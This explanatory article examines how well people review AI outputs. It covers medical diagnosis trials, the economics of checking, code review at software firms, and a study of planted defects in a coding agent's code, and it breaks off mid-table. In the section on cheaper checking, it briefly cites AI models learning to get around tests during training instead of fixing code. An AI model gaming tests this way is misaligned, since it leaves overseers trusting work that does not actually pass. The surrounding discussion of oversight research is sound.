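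The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions where every wrong answer counts the same. Each partner gives a calibrated probability, meaning that among all the invoices to which a partner gives a 60% chance of fraud, exactly 60% are fraudulent. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into one answer. It can do this in any way, such as averaging them or following the more confident partner, but it cannot use any record of how the partners' errors relate to each other. Under these assumptions, the only rules that never do worse than the *less* accurate partner are those that always follow the same partner, except when the other is completely certain.

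A small example, built with the method of their proof, shows how confidence can mislead. An AI and a clerk each estimate how likely each of 34 invoices is to be fraudulent.

| Invoices | Truth | AI's estimate | Clerk's estimate | AI alone | Clerk alone | More confident partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fraud | 60% | 20% | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | Honest | 60% | 0% | Wrong | Right | Right |
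| 12 | Honest | 0% | 20% | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 | Fraud | 20% | 60% | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Honest | 0% | 60% | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 12 | Honest | 20% | 0% | Right | Right | Right |
| **34** | | | | **29 right** | **29 right** | **28 right** |

Both partners are calibrated. For instance, the AI estimates a 20% chance of fraud for 15 invoices, and three of them are fraudulent. A partner who estimates 20% is 80% sure that the invoice is legitimate, which makes them more confident than a partner who is 60% sure of fraud. But on all six fraudulent invoices, the more confident partner is wrong. Each partner knows how often the invoices it rates at 20% turn out to be fraudulent, but not how often they do when the other partner rates them at 60%.

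If the company in the example follows the AI except when the clerk is certain, it gets 31 invoices right, which beats both partners. This is the exception in the theorem. In the reviewing formula, a reviewer who overrules the AI only when truly certain has an f of zero and can't lower accuracy. But people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, and the guarantee no longer holds when they are.

The other solution is to learn from records of past cases. In this example, an estimate of 60% from one partner and 20% from the other always means fraud, and a company that had learned this from past invoices could classify all 34 correctly. Peng and colleagues point out that successful methods for combining predictions tend to rely either on such learning or on partners whose judgments are independent. An employee's judgment is unlikely to be independent if they have already read the AI's answer.

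The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds in every possible situation, so it does not show that collaboration usually fails. It also does not cover writing, design or other work without a yes-or-no answer. But it undermines the idea that showing a reviewer the AI's confidence score is enough for the two together to beat the better of them alone.

### Doctors, AI and both

Medicine offers some of the clearest comparisons of humans alone, AI alone and the two together, because researchers can give doctors written cases with known answers. In a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh, 50 doctors worked through up to six cases each. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone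 scored far higher than either group.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing how doctors and the AI worked together. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and comment on both views. Some of the 70 doctors saw the AI's analysis first, and others saw it only after recording their own.

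A third study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), asked 46 doctors who treat skin conditions to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with passages from its sources and could change their own.

| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
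| 2024 trial, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The scoring differs between studies, so only comparisons within a row are exact. The 87.5% for dermatology was calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues published.

In both newer studies, AI helped the doctors substantially, but the doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone. Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the AI alone and the doctors using it, but with 70 doctors, their trial could easily have missed a gap of a few points. It used the same cases as the 2024 trial, and the AI alone scored about as well in both, so the better workflow may explain why doctors gained more in the newer trial. But the two trials recruited different doctors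 at different times, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

Who went first also affected the AI's diagnoses. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is less likely to expose the doctor's errors.

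The dermatology counts are detailed enough to fill in the reviewing formula. The AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the doctors gave the right final answer in 31 of these, so c was about 0.34. The AI was right in the other 644, and the doctors ended up wrong in 67 of them, so f was about 0.10. Overall, the doctors' final accuracy was 4.9 percentage points lower than that of the AI alone. Doctors with these values of c and f would improve on the AI alone only if its accuracy were below about 76%.

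In 61 of the 67 losses, the doctor started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the AI's right one. Trusting the AI more would have prevented some of these losses but would also have lowered c. The doctors' trust depended partly on the sources on the screen. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. Sources may therefore make a wrong answer more convincing as well as a right one, though these numbers are small.

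The AI in this study used Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could run on its own computers. On a larger set of similar questions, the same system scored 93% with GPT-5. If doctors treated that version's answers the same way, they would lose about 7 points instead of 5. They might well trust a better model more, but their behaviour would have to change enough to recover about 2 points to keep the loss at 5.

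Distrust of AI can also cancel out its benefit. A report on the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight.

Pooled medical evidence is still limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies of doctors working with language models. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a way that allowed pooling, and the combined result was too imprecise to show whether AI helped or harmed. In studies that compared doctors alone, AI alone and doctors with AI, doctors with AI did not consistently beat AI alone.

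Written cases also remove one of the main reasons to involve a doctor, which is that the doctor may have information the AI lacks. Both read the same text, just as a chess player and an engine see the same board. In a clinic, a doctor may notice that a patient is short of breath or has misunderstood a question. The three-way comparisons therefore show how well doctors judge an AI's reasoning, but they probably understate what doctors contribute with a patient in the room.

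### When the law requires a human

Many hospitals can't use the AI alone, however well it scores. Epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that US regulation and liability are based on a human supervising the AI, and that there is no reimbursement category for care without a clinician. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026), Hekler and Buettner argue that academic incentives favor studies in which AI outperforms doctors, although research on doctors assisted by AI is closer to regulatory requirements and clinical practice.

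On this view, augmentation is the right test, and the 2024 meta-analysis describes it as acceptable where legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent full automation. Recent medical results are good by that test. Besides the two studies above, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that an AI assistant raised doctors' diagnostic accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors followed 50.5% of guideline recommendations unaided and 70.0% after reviewing the AI's advice. A hospital choosing between doctors with AI and doctors without it has good reason to prefer doctors with AI.

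The objection settles which arrangements a hospital may use today, but the AI-alone score is still relevant. Hospitals can use it to measure how much accuracy they lose by requiring a human, which in the dermatology study was 36 extra wrong answers in 736. It also helps a hospital decide how the doctor should take part. A rule that a doctor must make the final decision could allow the doctor to work through every case from the beginning, or to start from the AI's answer and overrule it only on clear evidence. The two approaches can have very different values of c and f, and the hospital needs the AI-alone score to tell whether either one loses accuracy.

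Whether doctors and AI together beat the AI alone also matters for deciding whether the law should change. In a JAMA essay, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they relied on the 2024 meta-analysis and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone. The reviewing formula supports their reasoning if doctors keep overruling the AI as often as they do now. But most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and some ways of involving a doctor could still help even if doctors make results worse on average. Two of the four authors also have financial interests in medical AI.

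A legal requirement can change how well people review. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the AI's output could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. Overruling it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and taking the risk that the AI was right. The doctor therefore has a reason to order a biopsy even when their own judgment is better, which lowers c in the cases where the law relies on the doctor to correct the AI.

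## When checking an AI's work is worth the cost

A reviewer may make an AI's work more accurate and still cost more than the errors they prevent. Checking takes time, and much of that time is spent on outputs that were already correct. How much to check is therefore an economic choice, and the employee who makes it often does not bear the cost of mistakes.

### A rule for when to check

Checking an output is worthwhile when

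chance of an error × chance of catching it × cost of the error > cost of the check.

Suppose an error costs a company $2,000, a reviewer catches 40% of errors, and each review costs $30. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × $2,000 = $40, which is more than it costs. If 2% are wrong, it saves $16, for an average loss of $14. The break-even error rate is 3.75%. These figures ignore wrongful corrections, which the reviewer-gain formula includes. If the reviewer also spoiled 1% of correct outputs, at $2,000 each, a review would save $21 at the 5% error rate, less than it costs.

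Some cases can be worth checking even when the average error rate is too low to justify checking them all. Suppose 20 of 1,000 invoices are wrong, and 16 of the errors are among the 200 invoices from new suppliers. Each review costs $30. It saves $64 on average if the invoice is from a new supplier and $4 if it isn't. The company would lose $14,000 by checking every invoice but gain $6,800 by checking only those from new suppliers.

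The same reasoning applies to how thorough a review should be. If a $60 review catches 50% of errors instead of 40%, the extra $30 saves only $10 at a 5% error rate. Better models make fewer errors, so checking the same tasks saves less, but companies may also trust these models with larger tasks. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time and each error costs $10,000, checking its work is still worth up to $40, as in the first example.

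To apply the rule, a company has to know the AI's error rate, which it learns mainly by checking the AI's work. If it stops checking because errors have become rare, it may not notice when they become common again. Some reviews are therefore worth keeping for the information they provide, even if each one costs more than it saves.

### Why an employee may check too little

The rule assumes that whoever decides whether to check also bears the loss from an error. In a company, the employee does the checking, but the employer bears most of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this conflict. In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. If the check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task from scratch.

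Let a be the AI's accuracy and c the share of its errors that the worker catches, as in the reviewing formula. Let w be the worker's own accuracy, H the cost in effort of doing the task by hand, and V the effort spent on checking. If running the AI costs nothing, the options are:

| Worker's choice | Chance of success | Cost to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task by hand | w | H |
| Delegate without checking | a | 0 |
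| Delegate and check | a + (1 − a)cw | V + (1 − a)cH |

More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. The worker picks the option with the highest personal payoff, which depends on how much success matters to them and how much effort the task takes. If G is the difference to the worker between success and failure, checking is worthwhile for them when

(1 − a) × c × (Gw − H) > V.

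This is the same checking rule, but catching an error is worth less because redoing the task takes effort and may fail. The company makes the same calculation, but it usually gains more from success than the worker does and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

In the paper's illustration, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the company, which also counts 30% of the worker's effort as its own cost. The formulas give the results below for these values. Checking ability means the share of the AI's errors that the worker would catch with maximum effort.

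| Effort to do the task by hand | Checking ability | What the worker chooses | Success rate | Company's payoff with AI | Company's payoff without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | Delegate without checking | 65% | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 67% | Delegate and check | 80% | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 41% | Do it by hand | 75% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 42% | Delegate and check | 74% | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 67% | Delegate and check | 81% | 8.8 | 7.2 |

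In the top row, the most thorough check possible would take the worker 1 unit of effort and bring them about 0.7 in benefit, so they skip it, even though they are neither biased nor careless. The company would gain about 1.2 from the same check, even after counting its share of the effort.

In the model, a worker with a checking ability of 41% does every task by hand, while a nearly identical worker at 42% delegates every task. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks they delegate, so if delegating one task is slightly better for them than doing it by hand, delegating all of them is better still. A tiny improvement in checking ability can therefore switch a worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything. Here the switch makes the company slightly worse off, because the worker checks well enough to benefit personally from delegating but not well enough to match their own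 accuracy by hand.

A better AI can also make the company worse off. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who needs 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand and has a checking ability of 23% switches to delegating it without checking the AI's work. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and the company's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

The sudden switches occur partly because the model is simple. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grows with the share of work delegated, some workers delegated only part of their work and the transition became smoother. The conflict between worker and company remained, and it worsened when workers overestimated the AI. Rewarding workers for checks the company could observe reduced the harm.

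The model also assumes that workers never replace a correct output with a wrong one, although the doctors in the dermatology study sometimes did. This assumption may make checking look better than it is in practice. On the other hand, many employees care about their work for reasons other than personal payoff, which would lead them to check more than the model predicts.

Huang and colleagues showed how to estimate the model's parameters using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, but they did not test its predictions. The clinician was completely right on 17 cases when working alone and 15 when working with AI, while the AI alone was right on 14. Working with AI took about a third less time, and the formulas imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. These results are consistent with a worker trading accuracy for speed, but a difference of two cases could easily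 be chance.

### Does checking limit economic growth?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can work across roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to verify it. Two costs determine what happens to each task:

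- cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of checking the work depends on human experience and on how long errors take to appear. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show, and whoever approved it remains responsible in the meantime. More experienced people check faster, but if their wages rise faster than their speed, checking becomes more expensive.

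A company automates a task when doing so costs less than a human's wage, and can afford to verify it when the check fits within its budget. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | 40 | 30 |
| **Expensive to automate** | 10 | 20 |

Of these 100 tasks, AI can do 70 cheaply and people can afford to verify 50. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, here 20 percentage points, the "measurability gap". The gap understates the number of tasks at risk, because 30 are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. It is smaller than 30 because it subtracts the 10 tasks that people could afford to verify but AI can't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the 30 tasks as the real source of risk.

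As computing power grows, nearly every task becomes cheap to automate, while the number that people can afford to verify stays limited. That number may even shrink, because people learn to verify work partly by doing it, and a company that automates its junior jobs trains fewer future experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, which is evidence of fewer junior jobs but not yet of a shortage of experts.

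The model's conclusion that scarce verification limits growth depends on the strong assumption that an agent's work adds to productive capacity only if people can afford to verify it. But a company may profit from an agent that is right 98% of the time even if it doesn't check the agent's work, and under the checking rule, not checking can be sensible. The assumption is more reasonable where a rare error could be catastrophic.

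Even with this assumption, the core equations do not limit growth. Productive agent work equals the verifiable share of tasks multiplied by total agent work. If the share stays at 40%, doubling agent work still doubles productive work. Growth would stall only if the share fell about as fast as agent work increased. Catalini and colleagues argue that it will fall, because human hours can't grow as fast as the number of agents. But their equation for the verifiable share compares costs task by task and doesn't limit the total hours available for checking.

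The model also takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, so it leaves out how they would respond to a shortage of verifiers. A shortage would normally encourage companies to train more experts or invest in cheaper checks. None of the main parameters is estimated from data. The model therefore describes a possible bottleneck, but it can't be used to estimate how large the gap is today or when it would begin to slow growth.

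### Cheaper ways to check

Technology can make checking cheaper too. Programmers write tests that run in seconds, software can check every step of a mathematical proof, and AI reviewers can read code for much less than a person would charge. If checking gets cheaper as fast as production does, the gap doesn't have to widen.

Catalini and colleagues accept much of this. They describe proofs and protein structures as cases of "easy verification", where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it. But they also reclassify any check that becomes measurable, such as a software test, as part of execution, so verification means only the checking that nobody has managed to automate. Human verification then stays scarce almost by definition, which makes the theory harder to disprove. It is more useful to ask how much checking remains after the automated part.

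Even with tests and proofs, people still have to do some of the checking. A test covers only the cases its author thought of, and a proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement. Agents can also exploit weak tests. Catalini and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI models learned to get around tests during training instead of fixing the code.

Their main objection to AI reviewers is that a reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent it checks. The checking rule shows when this matters. Suppose 5% of an agent's outputs are wrong, each error costs $2,000, and a company adds an AI reviewer for $1 per output, believing it catches 80% of errors. Only 1% of outputs should then still be wrong, so a $30 human review that catches 40% of the remaining errors would save $8 per output, and the company drops it. If the AI reviewer catches only 10% of errors, 4.5% of outputs are still wrong,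 and the human review would have saved $36 per output, more than its $30 cost. The AI review is still worth buying because it saves $10 for $1, but the company should have measured how well it worked before dropping the human review.

How often AI reviewers miss the same errors as the agents they check has to be measured. Catalini and colleagues include a large penalty for these shared errors in their model, but they do not estimate its size.

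### What happened in software

Software is a good place to look for a verification bottleneck because AI writes a lot of code and companies record what happens to it. Programmers save sets of changes as commits, then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge those changes into the main code that colleagues can review. A release is a version packaged for users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work independently was large at the start of the production process and much smaller at the end:

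| Measure of output | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human work later in the process. For example, suppose a 1% increase in code initially raises output at the next stage by 0.5%. With this elasticity and no extra human effort, doubling the code would raise that output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

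The pattern supports the idea that people are a bottleneck, but verification may not be what slows them down. Between writing code and releasing a product, people also decide what to build, coordinate with colleagues and choose when to publish. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, so counting releases may understate the gain. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, so part of the apparent loss between code and release may be code that nobody needed.

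Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen overall across four app marketplaces, but their total use in the first three months after release had not risen in any marketplace. The new apps may be worse, or users may be slow to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for internal use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at one company, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

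AI probably caused a large part of this increase, though perhaps not all of it. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month and estimated that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so they could not separate AI's effect from that of other changes at the company. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may gain less.

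Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The shares in the table imply that the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The company was able to double its output despite limited human attention because it stopped requiring that attention for much of the work. This contradicts a simple version of the bottleneck claim, in which unreviewed work can't contribute to output,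 but it doesn't show whether the extra output was as good.

Other evidence suggests that less thorough review is common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI-related software projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. But about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use still received a human review, so the share of work reviewed can stay steady while reviewers comment much less. On public GitHub projects, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

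AI-written code may also take longer to review. At He and colleagues' company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size. The AI-authored ones did not go through more rounds of revision, but an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

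### What a revert rate can show

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The fall in the share of pull requests that were reverts is useful evidence that AI did not fill the product with changes that quickly broke it. If it had, developers would probably have undone more of them. But the number of reverts per developer still rose by an estimated 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, so the share fell because total output grew faster. The number of reverts may matter more to users than the share, because each failure can affect them.

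A revert rate says much less about the quality of review. It depends roughly on three things:

share reverted = error rate × share of errors that review misses × share of missed errors that someone later reverts.

Suppose 10% of changes contain an error, reviewers catch 40% of the errors, and developers later revert half of those that get through. The revert rate is 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3%. If a better AI reduces the error rate to 6% and reviewers stop catching anything, the revert rate is still 0.06 × 1 × 0.5 = 3%, even though review has become useless.

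The last term can change too. Developers who read less of the code may notice fewer problems, which would lower the revert rate without making the software better. They may also fix an error with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Silent defects, security holes and code that is hard to maintain may not lead to a revert for months or years. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability. Catalini and colleagues cite Google surveys that found an association between greater AI adoption and less stable software delivery, so the stable revert share at one company may not be typical.

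The company may still have been right to cut back on human review. Both before and after the change, humans approved about half of its pull requests without comment. If such reviews rarely caught errors, extending them to every new pull request would have taken a lot of reviewers' time and prevented few errors. To apply the checking rule, the company would need to know how many errors its human reviewers catch, which a revert rate doesn't measure.

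## How often reviewers catch an AI's mistakes

Companies rarely know what share of an AI's errors their reviewers catch, because errors that everyone misses leave no record. Researchers can measure this share by planting errors and counting the ones people find. When they did this with a coding agent, participants repaired 39% of the errors that no test revealed, and most of those who missed one were confident that their code was right.

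In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that once a machine does the routine work, the person supervising it gets less of the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later researchers found that people tend to monitor reliable machines less closely. They used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. A reviewer may therefore miss an AI's error because they didn't look for it or no longer know enough to recognise it.

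### Hidden defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In one task, the agent had to write a function that adds up what each member owes. The agent put its code straight into the file, and participants could then read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. The code had to pass a set of automatic tests before participants could hand it in, and the researchers warned them that these tests covered only basic functionality.

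The researchers decided in advance whether the agent's first attempt would contain a defect. Participants worked in two rounds of three tasks, and each round included one task of each type:

| Agent's first attempt | Automatic tests | How a participant could find the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | There was no problem to find |
| Silent defect | Pass | By reading the code, thinking through the requirements or running a well-chosen test |
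| Visible defect | Fail | From a comment that came with the failed test |

Participants readily spotted the visible defects. They repaired 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. This makes c 0.39 in the reviewing formula, close to the 0.34 for doctors in the dermatology study. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants broke correct code, so f is unknown.

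Results varied widely between tasks. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 participants repaired it. In another task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room. It used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00. Only 1 of 12 participants repaired this defect. Participants spent longer on this task than on the billing task, 8.7 minutes compared with 6.1, and were nearly as confident in the result. With different defects, the overall figure could easily have been well above or below 39%.

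The participants were also young, averaging 25, and only seven rated themselves as advanced programmers, so experienced professionals might do better. Participants had little at stake, and one told the researchers that the tasks did not seem important enough to deserve much effort. On the other hand, four of the six tasks began with faulty code, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer whose agent is right 98% of the time.

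### Where a review breaks down

To repair a silent defect, a reviewer usually has to suspect a particular problem, find evidence of it, understand the evidence and fix the code. Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to work out which of these steps each of the 71 reviews reached.

| Stage of the review | Reviews that reached it | What stopped the others |
|---|---|---|
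| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 | 6 relied on the required tests alone |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only general checks |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 examined a different risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Repaired it | 26 | 4 did not manage to fix it |

Participants repaired two more defects without going through all these stages, which brings the total to 28.

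Of the 43 failed reviews, 29 ended before the participant had examined any specific risk. Nearly all participants did some extra checking, but many only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. The billing task shows why this was not enough. If a member pays a $50 charge and then gets a $50 refund, the total should be zero, but the agent's code would still show $50. A single refund test could expose the defect, but testing a cancelled charge would not, because the code handles cancelled charges correctly.

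Once participants had examined a task-specific risk, they repaired the defect in 26 of 40 cases. The 14 failures were spread fairly evenly over the later stages. In five cases, the participant had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not realise what it meant, so better evidence alone would not have led to a repair.

Participants generally did not know when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.3 when they had repaired the defect and 4.1 when they had missed it. A company would therefore learn little about which work needs a second look by asking reviewers how sure they were.

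Time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether participants caught the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that difference must come from fixing and retesting the code after finding the defect, so it does not establish that another five minutes of review would turn a miss into a catch.

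Successful reviewers also paused more, spending 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% in failed reviews. This is consistent with stopping to read and think. Neither eye tracking nor heart measurements reliably distinguished successful reviews from failed ones. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish them either, so an employer could not identify careful reviewers by monitoring how busy they looked.

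Dissanayake and colleagues found that self-rated thoroughness was related to success only when they compared the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants repaired one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves an average of 0.9 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a bug may itself make someone feel thorough.

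Beginners repaired 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding an agent's mistakes.

### What makes reviewers suspicious

The share of participants who recognised the defect rose from 31% in the first round to 54% in the second, although the share who went beyond the required tests stayed at about nine in ten. Between the rounds, participants had seen how their first three solutions performed, and some said that an unexpected failure had made them more careful. This feedback may explain the improvement, but every participant received it, so the improvement could also have come from practice alone.

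Seeing a visible failure seemed to help participants repair silent defects only briefly. They repaired 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. That one success may have restored their trust in the agent. But only six people had a correct task in between, and one more repair would have doubled that group's repair rate. Across the whole experiment, participants repaired about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already met the visible failure in that round.

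Checking less after a run of successes can be sensible rather than biased. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described examining a system's work at first and then leaving it alone once it seemed reliable. Under the checking rule, this is sensible if the successes show that errors have become rare. It is a mistake if the next task is different or if the earlier work had defects that nobody found.

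### How developers review agents at work

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers how they oversee agents in their own jobs, whereas laboratory studies have people review short pieces of code for a researcher. Most of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day.

They did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, for example by listing commands it must never run. They also drafted plans with it and broke large jobs into small ones, partly to leave less to review and repair later. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they did, they mostly glanced at its log or noticed that it was taking unusually long. Some found it easier to stop an agent that had gone wrong and start again than to correct it.

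Developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight, and they described two reasons why it is hard. They understood the agent's code less well than code they had written themselves. And whenever they asked for a correction, the agent might change something else as well, so they felt they had to review everything again. Many responded by taking shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How an error can get through |
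|---|---|
| Judging the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests don't cover the defect |
| Skimming the code, or the agent's summary of it | The defect is in a detail that looks ordinary |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't tell that the answer is wrong |

These shortcuts can stop a review at the same stages as in the experiment. A developer who accepts passed tests as proof doesn't consider what they left out. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is a particular problem because developers then skip checks where they are least able to notice an error by chance. One developer had reviewed every line of a feature he shipped in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and thought the lines "looked legit".

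Another developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. As with AI reviewers, this helps less if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Developers took shortcuts only in some of their work. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked, while others let agents run almost freely on prototypes. This fits the checking rule, under which scrutiny should match the stakes, so Dhanorkar and colleagues have good reason to describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. However, we can't tell from the interviews how many errors the shortcuts let through.

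The sample has limits too. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. Agents now take on much longer tasks, where a quick look at the finished work may reveal less.

A later survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), suggests that partial review is common. Only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99% had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The 99% figure is weak evidence of careless review, because someone who accepts hundreds of changes will probably accept a faulty one eventually, whether an AI or a person wrote the code.

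### Overruling the AI at the wrong times

Reviewers can also reject good recommendations, as the doctors in the dermatology study sometimes did. In two experiments with other professionals, such rejections affected the results as much as blind trust did.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so every decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, and recruiters received feedback on them.

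The table covers the other 32. The recruiters' results are the averages for the group without AI plus the estimated effect of each AI.

| Recruiters' AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Share of AI recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
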